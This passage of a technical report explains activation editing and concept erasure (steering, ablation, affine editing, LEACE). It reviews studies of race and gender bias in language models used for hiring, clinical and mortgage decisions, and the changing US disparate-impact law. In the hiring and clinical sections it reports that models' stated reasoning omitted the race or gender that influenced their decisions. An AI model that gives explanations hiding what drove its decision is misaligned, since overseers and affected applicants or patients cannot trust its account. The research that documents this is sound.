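steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·u)u

affine editing: h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

where v is the direction to add, α is the strength, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.

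Suppose a layer has two neurons, u is (1, 0), and the projections average 3 for women and 1 for men, so b is 2. The table shows what happens to an applicant whose activation is (2.8, 4).

| Edit | New value of neuron 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with αv = (−2, 0) | 2.8 − 2 | (0.8, 4) |
| Ablation | 2.8 − 2.8 | (0, 4) |
| Affine editing | 2.8 − (2.8 − 2) | (2, 4) |

Steering shifts every applicant's projection by the same amount, so it moves a typical woman to where a typical man was and keeps the differences between applicants. Ablation and affine editing give every applicant the same projection, which makes gender unreadable along this direction. Ablation sets the projection to 0, which is outside the range between the two group means, and later layers may respond unpredictably to values that were rare in training. Affine editing sets it to 2, a value that ordinary applicants have.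 The two edits are the same only if the midpoint between the group means is 0.

Steering tests whether shifting a representation along the concept's direction can change the output, while ablation and affine editing test whether the output depends on differences that already exist between people. A large enough shift in almost any direction may change the output, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with shifts of the same size in other directions. The results are easiest to interpret when the shift is no larger than the real difference between the groups.

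### What linear erasure guarantees

Ablating one probe's direction may leave a concept readable. In the earlier example of a layer where neuron 1 averages one unit higher for women and neuron 2 has the same average for both, the CAV was proportional to (1, −0.8). Ablating it leaves the group means 0.62 apart, so a new probe can still predict gender. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until new probes can no longer predict the concept. In this example, a second round would remove everything left of the two-neuron layer.

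Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a shorter way. They proved that no linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean activations. An edit only has to make the means equal, and their method does this with the smallest possible average change. For two groups the formula is

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

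where δ is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix over everyone. If the two neurons have a correlation of 0.8 within each gender and the groups are equally large, this leaves neuron 2 alone and sets neuron 1 to

h₁′ = μ₁ + 0.8 × (h₂ − μ₂)

Affine editing along (1, 0) would set neuron 1 to μ₁ for everyone. LEACE keeps the part of neuron 1 that is predictable from neuron 2, which reduces the average squared change from 1.25 to 0.61.

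Small edits matter for a causal test because large ones also remove other information. Belrose and colleagues used two methods, INLP and LEACE, to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still identify parts of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most when applied to layer 6, whereas LEACE did the most damage at layer 11. An analyst relying on INLP would have misidentified the layer where grammar matters most.

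The choice of method affects how large a concept's influence appears. Erasing parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between neurons raised the error to 3.24, although both methods make the average activations equal across parts of speech.

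### What stays readable after erasure

Making the groups' mean activations equal blocks only linear classifiers. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups have a mean of 0, but a rule that checks whether the value is far from 0 identifies every woman. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

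Editing a model's internal states can make a concept easier to recover from them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) moved internal states of Llama-2-7B towards the other gender, then trained new probes to recover the original gender. The probes were right 78.1% of the time before any edit and 99.3% after ordinary steering, although steering had made the model favour words of the target gender in 92.6% of cases. Swapping the two groups' positions keeps them separate, so a new probe can learn the reverse of the old rule, but this alone does not explain why accuracy rose. The paper's own non-linear method lowered accuracy to 63.3%, but it also lowered the accuracy of probes for a person's profession from 56.2% to 49.5%.

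Erasure over a whole population also leaves differences among people with the same outcome. In the lending table at the start, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Suppose a score averages one point more for qualified applicants than for unqualified ones in both groups. If erasure makes the two groups' average scores equal, then

m(B) + 0.3 = m(A) + 0.5

where m is the average score of a group's unqualified applicants. Group B's unqualified applicants must therefore score 0.2 points higher than group A's, and so must its qualified ones. Anyone who knows who is qualified can use the score to help guess an applicant's group.

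*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear methods cannot make the mean activations of protected groups equal both overall and within each task label if the protected attribute is associated with the label and the activations keep a linear signal for the task. The paper tested LEACE, which equalizes the overall means, on four image networks and 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four networks, the erased attribute remained detectable among people with the same task label. The paper's alternative equalizes the means within each task label and lets the overall means differ. Both methods' guarantees hold exactly only for the data used to fit the edit.

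This remaining information can matter when someone retrains a classifier. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap between how often a classifier recognised men's and women's professions. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. After they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

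### Hiring decisions

Developers who use a language model to screen résumés often add an instruction not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions work under realistic conditions and whether editing inside the model works better. They took 111 information technology résumés, used names to signal the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (female or male), and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over all four.

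With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was about two percentage points or less in the four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, location and culture description from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps rose to as much as 12 points and always favoured Black over White and female over male candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

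GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks took race and gender directions from a separate synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios. In each layer, they took the difference in mean activations, divided each neuron's value by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. They then applied affine editing in every layer and at every token. The gaps always fell below 2.5 points, and typically below one.

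The cost varied by model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Points lost | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not equalise the groups by accepting or rejecting nearly everyone. In preliminary tests, plain ablation also worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations cause this. If both group means lie far from zero, ablation moves an activation much further than affine editing does.

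Another test replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A college also signals prestige and region, so the preference alone does not prove that the models inferred race. But the edit sharply reduced the gap, even though its race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is the study's best evidence that the direction captures more than a reaction to names.

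The models' stated reasoning did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of biased commercial models for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which they did not edit, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal flipped its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

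Later research supports the direction of these gaps. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Among candidates with the same qualifications, models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Across ten models compared before and after this training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty more than doubled. The study did not test any edits, but an edit built only for race and gender might leave the disability penalty in place.

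*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, although steering the same models along a direction for expertise noticeably changed how many people they hired. The lack of a gap is compatible with Karvonen and Marks's results, in which gaps appeared and disappeared with small changes to the prompt.

### Race directions that depend on the prompt

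Karvonen and Marks took their directions from unrelated data partly because an earlier study had found that such directions often fail to transfer. In that study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to decide on invented university and job applications in which only the name hinted at race. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of White applicants and 49.75% of Black applicants. Instructions not to discriminate often increased the bias or made the model accept or reject nearly everyone.

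The researchers looked for a subspace, a set of several directions, that carries race. They took pairs of applications and replaced one part of the target's activation with the same part of the source's:

h′(t) = P⊥h(t) + Ph(s)

P projects onto the subspace, and P⊥ projects onto everything at right angles to it. The method searches for the subspace where this swap gives the same decision as writing the source's name on the target's application. The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, and the decisions matched in up to 85% of cases.

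They then either ablated the 500-dimensional subspace or replaced each applicant's component in it with the average over all races, which resembles affine editing. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, is 100 times the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions when the same application carries names from four racial groups.

| Task | Original | Averaging | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 2.60 |
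| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 0.00 |

Ablation's perfect score in hiring is meaningless because the edited model rejected everyone. Averaging was more reliable. It raised the overall acceptance rate by 5.0 points in admissions and 2.3 points in hiring.

To test transfer, Nguyen and Tan took the subspace found with admissions prompts and used averaging in other settings.

| New setting | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate |
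|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 points |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 points |

Only the transfer to hiring succeeded. With the bulleted list, the model accepted about 4% of applicants instead of 41%, which left little room for bias. When the prompt stated race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well (5.05), so the race subspace contributed little. Removing a random 500-dimensional subspace also lowered the score, to 3.95, which makes the success in hiring less clear. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

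### A race latent in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, edited latents from sparse autoencoders instead of directions computed from group averages. They ran hospital discharge summaries through Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and trained a linear classifier to predict from the latents whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

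In both models, the latent most predictive of race responded to phrases such as "African American". By itself, it had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to "cocaine", "incarceration", gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

To test whether the latent affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace increased its activation:

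z′(r) = z(r) + α × z(max)

Here z(r) is the race latent's activation, z(max) is the largest activation of any latent on that input, and α is the steering strength. They then converted the latents back into neuron activations. The models answered whether the patient in each of 500 hospital-stay summaries was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering with a latent for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. Although the prompt required the models to include the patient's race in their output, none of their explanations listed race as a reason.

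The size of the increase is partly due to the researchers' choice of α, which they set to produce many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. Increasing the latent may also strengthen "cocaine" and "incarceration" along with "Black", so some of the predicted belligerence could come directly from those concepts. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of a harmful association within the latent than of an effect of race alone.

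Ablating the latent worked well as a remedy in a simple task. The models wrote 500 short case descriptions for each of three conditions, and the table shows the share that featured a Black patient.

| Condition | Before | Instruction against stereotypes | Latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

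Ahsan and Wallace also tested more realistic tasks, using patient notes that were identical except for the stated race. The models answered yes or no to whether a patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or whether a patient in pain should receive medication. Before any edit, race shifted the log-odds of "yes" by between 0.15 and 0.51 in either direction. An increase of 0.15 raises the odds by about 16%, and an increase of 0.51 raises them by about two thirds. The smaller model was more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, and the larger one was more likely to recommend it for White patients.

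Ahsan and Wallace ablated all the race latents they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This had no effect on the racial difference in three of the five tests and reduced it by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. Ablating race latents in five layers at once did not help. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the cocaine abuse test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that realistic tasks spread race over more of the representation and mix it with clinical concepts. If so, removing race more thoroughly would also remove medical information.

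### Mortgage decisions without a racial gap

Editing has also revealed sensitivity to race in models whose decisions look equal. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or White applicant. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with names suggesting a Black applicant and 27.27% of the others, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the last layer.

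They added this difference to the model's activations for 32 White applicants it had approved. In layers 18 to 24, adding it with a strength of 40 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. Steering the activations for approved Black applicants in the opposite direction changed few decisions, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals.

A strength of 40 means moving an applicant by 40 times the average difference between the groups. In the worked example with means of 3 and 1, that is a shift of 80. Changing the name from one group to the other, which is a natural test at a strength of about 1, had almost no effect. The experiment therefore shows that a large push along this direction can change decisions, but it doesn't show that race influences the model's ordinary decisions.

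As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann computed difference vectors between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. But these vectors were much shorter, so the same strength produced a smaller edit. Scaling them to the same length as the race vectors would show more clearly whether the flips depend on race or only on the size of the edit.

The results on other models are mixed. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also made equal decisions while their internal differences grew. In Qwen, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. In Llama, steering did not reliably flip decisions, because the model became unlikely to give either of the two permitted answers. Sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents yielded no latent for race in Gemma-3, although steering with the average difference had a strong effect.

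### An image network guided by text

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" to mean guiding an image network with a written prompt, rather than adding a direction. Six added layers pass information from the prompt to the network, which then highlights the matching part of a picture. When shown four women who differed only in apparent race and given the prompt "the man", the network selected the Black woman 75.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. It selected a Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for prompts about crime than for prompts about occupations.

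Azizi and colleagues tried to remove this bias by projecting four gender and race directions out of the prompt's representation. The network then located the woman in response to "the woman" only 4.6% of the time, down from 99.6%, and selected men for every prompt. Switching off one of the six added layers did less damage. It reduced the effect of crime prompts from 9.2 to 0.5 points, but also lowered general accuracy at locating things from 82.6% to 66.4%.

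Retraining the added layers worked better than either edit. The share for "the man" fell to 29.4% and the effect of crime prompts to 1.4 points, while general accuracy stayed at 81.9%. Prompts did not erase protected attributes either. A probe predicted gender from the original network with 90% accuracy, and with 78% accuracy when the prompt directed the network to "the wall".

### Why the results differ

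Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. In the case descriptions, the model had to choose a patient's race, so ablating a latent for "African American" acted almost directly on the answer. In the diagnostic tasks, the note already included the patient's race, which could affect the answer through many other concepts. The image network needed gender to follow a prompt like "the woman", so removing gender was bound to cause errors. A hiring model can judge experience and education without using a candidate's gender, which makes hiring a favourable case for editing.

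The effect of an edit also depends on how researchers find the direction. The difference between two groups' average activations includes even small contributions from many neurons. A latent from a sparse autoencoder captures one recurring pattern, and other latents may carry the rest of the difference. This would explain why Tripathy and Buckmann could steer with the average difference but found no race latent, and why ablating several latents had so little effect in the clinical tasks.

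Using more directions does not necessarily help. Karvonen and Marks compared two racial groups and needed only one race direction per layer. Making the means of four groups equal requires at most three. Nguyen and Tan's subspace had 500 directions, about a quarter of the layer's dimensions, and they fitted it to decisions on one kind of prompt. It could easily have included information about the application's layout or the decision itself, which would explain both the poor transfer and the blanket rejections.

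The two hiring studies also differ in model size and in where they edited. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token in models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and token position in models with 12 to 27 billion. Any of these differences could explain the better transfer. To find out which one does, researchers would have to apply both kinds of edit to the same model and prompts, changing one factor at a time.

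## What a protected concept's influence shows about fairness

Du and colleagues treat a protected concept's influence as proof of discrimination. They conclude that a network discriminates against women if the concept "not woman" raises its confidence that a photograph shows a doctor. But influence measures how a model responds when one concept changes, while most measures of fairness compare outcomes across groups of people. Approval rates for two racial groups can be equal under a model that uses race and differ under one that has no term for it.

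### Equal outcomes with race, unequal outcomes without it

The loan score, 2 × income − 1 × postcode, gives group B 0.6 points less on average because most of its members live in postcode 1. Suppose the lender compensates for this with a third term:

s = 2 × income − 1 × postcode + 0.6 × group

where group is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Both groups now average −0.2. The table compares the two scores, counting applicants with above-average incomes as qualified.

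| | Original score | Score with the group term |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 46% and 35% | 46% and 46% |
| Approval rate among the qualified, A and B | 92% and 69% | 92% and 87% |
| Same income and postcode, same score? | Yes | No |

The original score does not use the applicant's group, but it fails demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Adding the group term restores demographic parity and narrows the gap in opportunity, but reduces individual fairness. In postcode 1, an applicant with an income of 0.3 now scores 0.2 if she belongs to group B and −0.4 if she belongs to group A.

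These verdicts depend on how "qualified" and "similar" are defined. If flood damage makes postcode a real sign of credit risk, and only applicants with an original score above zero would repay, then the original score approves every qualified applicant in both groups and so satisfies equality of opportunity. If only income counts as relevant, both scores violate individual fairness, because both penalise postcode 1.

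Popoola and Sheppard describe a less visible use of group membership. Two loan applicants differ only in their protected group, and both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. The equal decisions hide this difference, but if both applicants took on more debt, the one with the heavier penalty would lose the loan first.

Concept methods can also indicate that race influences a model that has no separate representation of it. In the original loan score, postcode predicts group correctly for 80% of applicants and income does not predict it at all, so a probe for group B would point along postcode. Moving in that direction always lowers the score. An analyst would report that the concept "group B" counts against applicants, although she had only measured the effect of postcode.

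### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law treats the two loan scores under separate doctrines. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) distinguishes disparate treatment, which requires proof of intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which covers practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects. Deliberately adding 0.6 points for group B is disparate treatment, whatever the approval rates. The postcode penalty may be disparate impact, unless the lender chose it to exclude group B.

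Equal outcomes do not necessarily protect an employer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits adjusting employment test scores by race or sex (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, 2023). In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court also rejected the "bottom-line" defence that an employer could excuse an exam's disparate impact by pointing to the final promotion figures. An employer who hired using the adjusted score could therefore face complaints from group A about the added points and from group B about the use of postcode.

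Group B's complaint would depend on whether using postcode counts as a separate practice. Title VII requires claimants to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity, unless they can show that the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis. Postcode is easy to separate from income in the loan score, but separating the elements of a deep network's decision is only as reliable as the attribution method used.

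Disparate treatment is also a poor fit for a concept the network learned by itself, because nobody intended the network to use race. A court would probably have to examine what the lender knew and did, such as whether it kept using the network after an audit found the concept's influence.

The Supreme Court will decide whether proof of intentional discrimination requires disproportionate harm. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse the school district of designing a race-neutral policy to disadvantage Asian American children. Students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter a lottery for four selective schools. Lower courts dismissed the lawsuit because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their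 share of applicants. The ruling will matter most for models that act on race through proxies, since the disputed policy does not mention race.

The disparate-impact doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to FindLaw, the Supreme Court found in that case that a company's job requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were unrelated to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, but federal agencies have now largely stopped enforcing it. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts (Department of Education, 2026).

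The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on employment binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. It would keep disparate impact only as "an evidentiary mechanism to smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). The EEOC has since submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII has not changed, and the law firm Ogletree notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions.

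In lending, liability for disparate impact depends on the type of loan. A federal rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit opportunity, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the doctrine still applies to residential mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and to other loans under some state laws. A lender that uses the postcode score could face a federal disparate-impact claim over a mortgage but probably not over a credit card.

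LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports a change relevant to clinical models: on 24 July 2026, the federal health department removed the disparate impact provisions from its rules for programmes that receive federal money.

### Legitimate dependence

A model can depend on something correlated with a protected attribute for a good reason. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, holds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. According to HR-Guide's *EEO*, once a claimant has shown in court that a practice has a substantial adverse effect on a group, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Justice Department would require employers to show only that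 the practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. It would also require claimants to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

Dutch speakers did better with both human examiners and the networks that graded spoken English, so demographic parity between first languages would force the grader to ignore part of the skill that the test measures. Comparing candidates with equal human scores avoids this, but the comparison would be biased if the examiners favour a Dutch accent.

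In medicine, a disease may be more common in one group. Suppose it affects 10% of group B and 5% of group A, and a patient has a symptom that is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives

group B: (0.10 / 0.90) × 4 = 0.44, a probability of 31%

group A: (0.05 / 0.95) × 4 = 0.21, a probability of 17%

A doctor with no other information would have reason to treat the two patients differently. But if a test result multiplies both patients' odds by 200, their probabilities become 96% and 91%, and group membership hardly matters.

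Ahsan and Wallace make a similar distinction. They considered population rates inappropriate for judging one patient's history, even though some of the conditions in their diagnostic tests are more common among Black patients. In their pain test, every patient should have received medication, so any effect of race was an error. Whether the influence of race is legitimate therefore depends on what race adds to the information already available, and the size of a concept's influence does not measure this.

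### Removing a concept without equalising outcomes

Ahsan and Wallace write that completely removing a model's ability to represent and use race would enforce demographic parity. The original loan score is a counterexample, because it ignores group membership and still fails demographic parity.

Linear erasure also removes the average effect of proxies, but it equalises only the groups' averages. Suppose that after erasure both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. If the lender approves applicants who score above 1, it approves 16% of group A and 31% of group B.

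Removing a concept can even create a gap in opportunity. Imagine a blood marker that averages 2 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones in group A. In group B it runs one unit lower, at 1 and −1. Within each category the standard deviation is 1. A model that adds one unit for patients in group B and refers everyone above 1 for treatment handles both groups equally well:

| | Sick patients referred, A and B | Healthy patients referred, A and B |
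|---|---|---|
| Group membership used | 84% and 84% | 16% and 16% |
| Group membership removed | 84% and 50% | 16% and 2% |

Without the adjustment, half of the sick patients in group B go untreated. In this case, the protected concept's influence secures equality of opportunity.

No edit can satisfy every measure if the groups differ in how many people qualify. Popoola and Sheppard cite impossibility theorems to this effect, and the lending table at the start of the report allows a short proof of one case. There, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Let t be the approval rate for qualified applicants and f the rate for unqualified ones. Equalised odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups, and demographic parity then requires

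0.5t + 0.5f = 0.3t + 0.7f

This holds only if t = f, meaning the lender approves unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones. Equality of opportunity alone is easier to combine with demographic parity, because the lender can approve more unqualified applicants from group B, as in the earlier example.

### Faces, names and self-reports

All of these arguments assume that "race" or "gender" is the right name for the concept. A direction represents whatever distinguishes the analyst's examples, and race can mean several things. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, adapt a sociological scheme that separates the race people report from the race others perceive. It also matches each kind of measurement to the outcomes it suits. Three common sources of examples fit the scheme as follows:

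| Examples | What they measure | Outcomes for which this is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs sorted by annotators | Race as others judge it from appearance | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Names | Race as others infer it from language, accent or surname | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Boxes ticked on a form | Self-classification among fixed options | Disease rates, population statistics |

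One person can fall into different categories under these measurements. A woman who identifies as Black may have a surname that recruiters associate with White applicants, so a direction built from names would group her with them. That may be right for a résumé screener, which receives her name but not her racial identity, and wrong for a study of disease rates.

Researchers often do not know which measurement of a protected concept they have. Hanna and colleagues examine the field's best-known dispute, over whether COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, is biased against Black defendants. The data came from a county sheriff's office, and one of the journalists who analysed them did not know how the county had classified people by race.

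### Race and gender as social categories

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that social practices and expectations partly make sex and race what they are, and that these categories are not individual traits that then cause other things.

The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. A common causal analysis separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through the choice of department. It assumes modularity, meaning that one can change or block either path without changing anything else, including the meaning of "sex".

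Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of it. A single Catholic can reject the belief, but if the whole religion dropped it, "Catholic" would mean something else. They argue that the expectation that men study mathematics is likewise part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society.

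An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes acts irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered such people away from mathematics and towards the humanities, rejecting them would become the kind of discrimination that concerns the law, even though the physical trait would be the same.

If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the contrast between the two loan scores weakens. Where people live may be part of what race means in a segregated city, so a penalty for postcode 1 could act on race even if the score has no variable for race. They also doubt that the traditional grounds for separating disparate treatment from disparate impact are sound. They do not claim that every practice that acts on a social category is wrong, and they leave open which ones are.

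One reply is that researchers can still vary the cues. Hanna and colleagues describe a proposal by Sen and Wasow to treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which, such as a name, an experimenter can change. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a similar defence, that an experiment can change how others perceive a person's race. The paper objects that this defence serves mainly to justify a convenient assumption, since researchers must first specify what the category is.

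The reply is strong for claims about influence in neural networks. If changing the name on a résumé changes a screening model's decision, the name caused the difference, and a real applicant with that name would bear the consequences. An analyst can also hold the rest of the network's activations fixed, which nobody can do with a society. The objection applies to the inference that a model responds to race because it responds to these names. A network could have a direction for earlobes with exactly the same influence as a direction for race, and only facts about society would make one finding more serious than the other.

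The problem remains when an algorithm finds the categories. Hanna and colleagues discuss a proposal to replace official racial categories with "race-like" ones that an algorithm derives from patterns of segregation. They object that the existing categories still affect people's lives and that users would interpret the new ones as race anyway. The same risk arises when an analyst names a latent from a sparse autoencoder.

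### Two-valued labels

Most of the experiments on race and gender in language models compare two groups, such as women and men or Black and White people. Ahsan and Wallace, for example, left out other racial groups because those samples were too small. Official categories are less simple than these pairs. According to Hanna and colleagues, the US government adopted a standard of five racial and ethnic groups in 1977 and revised it in 1997 to let people give several answers.

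A single direction cannot separate three racial groups equally well, and editing activations along one direction can leave differences between the groups. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (1, 0) for Black applicants, (−1, 0) for White applicants and (0, 2) for Asian applicants. Setting neuron 1 to 0 for everyone makes the first two averages equal. If the score adds or subtracts neuron 2's activation, the average score for Asian applicants still differs from that of the other two groups by two points. The edit would appear completely successful in a test limited to Black and White applicants.

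### People in several protected groups

Equal rates by race and equal rates by gender can coexist with large differences between combinations of the two. In this example, the four combinations are equally large and the figures are approval rates:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| White | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Separate checks for race and gender find perfect demographic parity, although Black women have a third of Black men's chance of approval.

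TCAV can miss the same pattern. Let r be 1 for Black and −1 for White applicants, and g be 1 for women and −1 for men. The approval rates then follow

p = 0.4 − 0.2 × r × g

The derivative with respect to r is −0.2 for women and +0.2 for men. Half of the derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score for "Black" is 0.5, which counts as a sign of a meaningless direction in TCAV's significance test. Testing women and men separately would give scores of 0 and 1.

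The audit of face classifiers avoided this mistake by dividing photographs into four groups by gender and skin tone, as Du and colleagues report.

Dividing a sample this way soon leaves too few people in each group for reliable estimates. Two genders, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people contains 25 per combination on average. In a group of 25, an approval rate of 40% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the whole sample. Popoola and Sheppard describe a measure for intersecting groups that uses shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it can also make a real disadvantage in a small group look smaller than it is.
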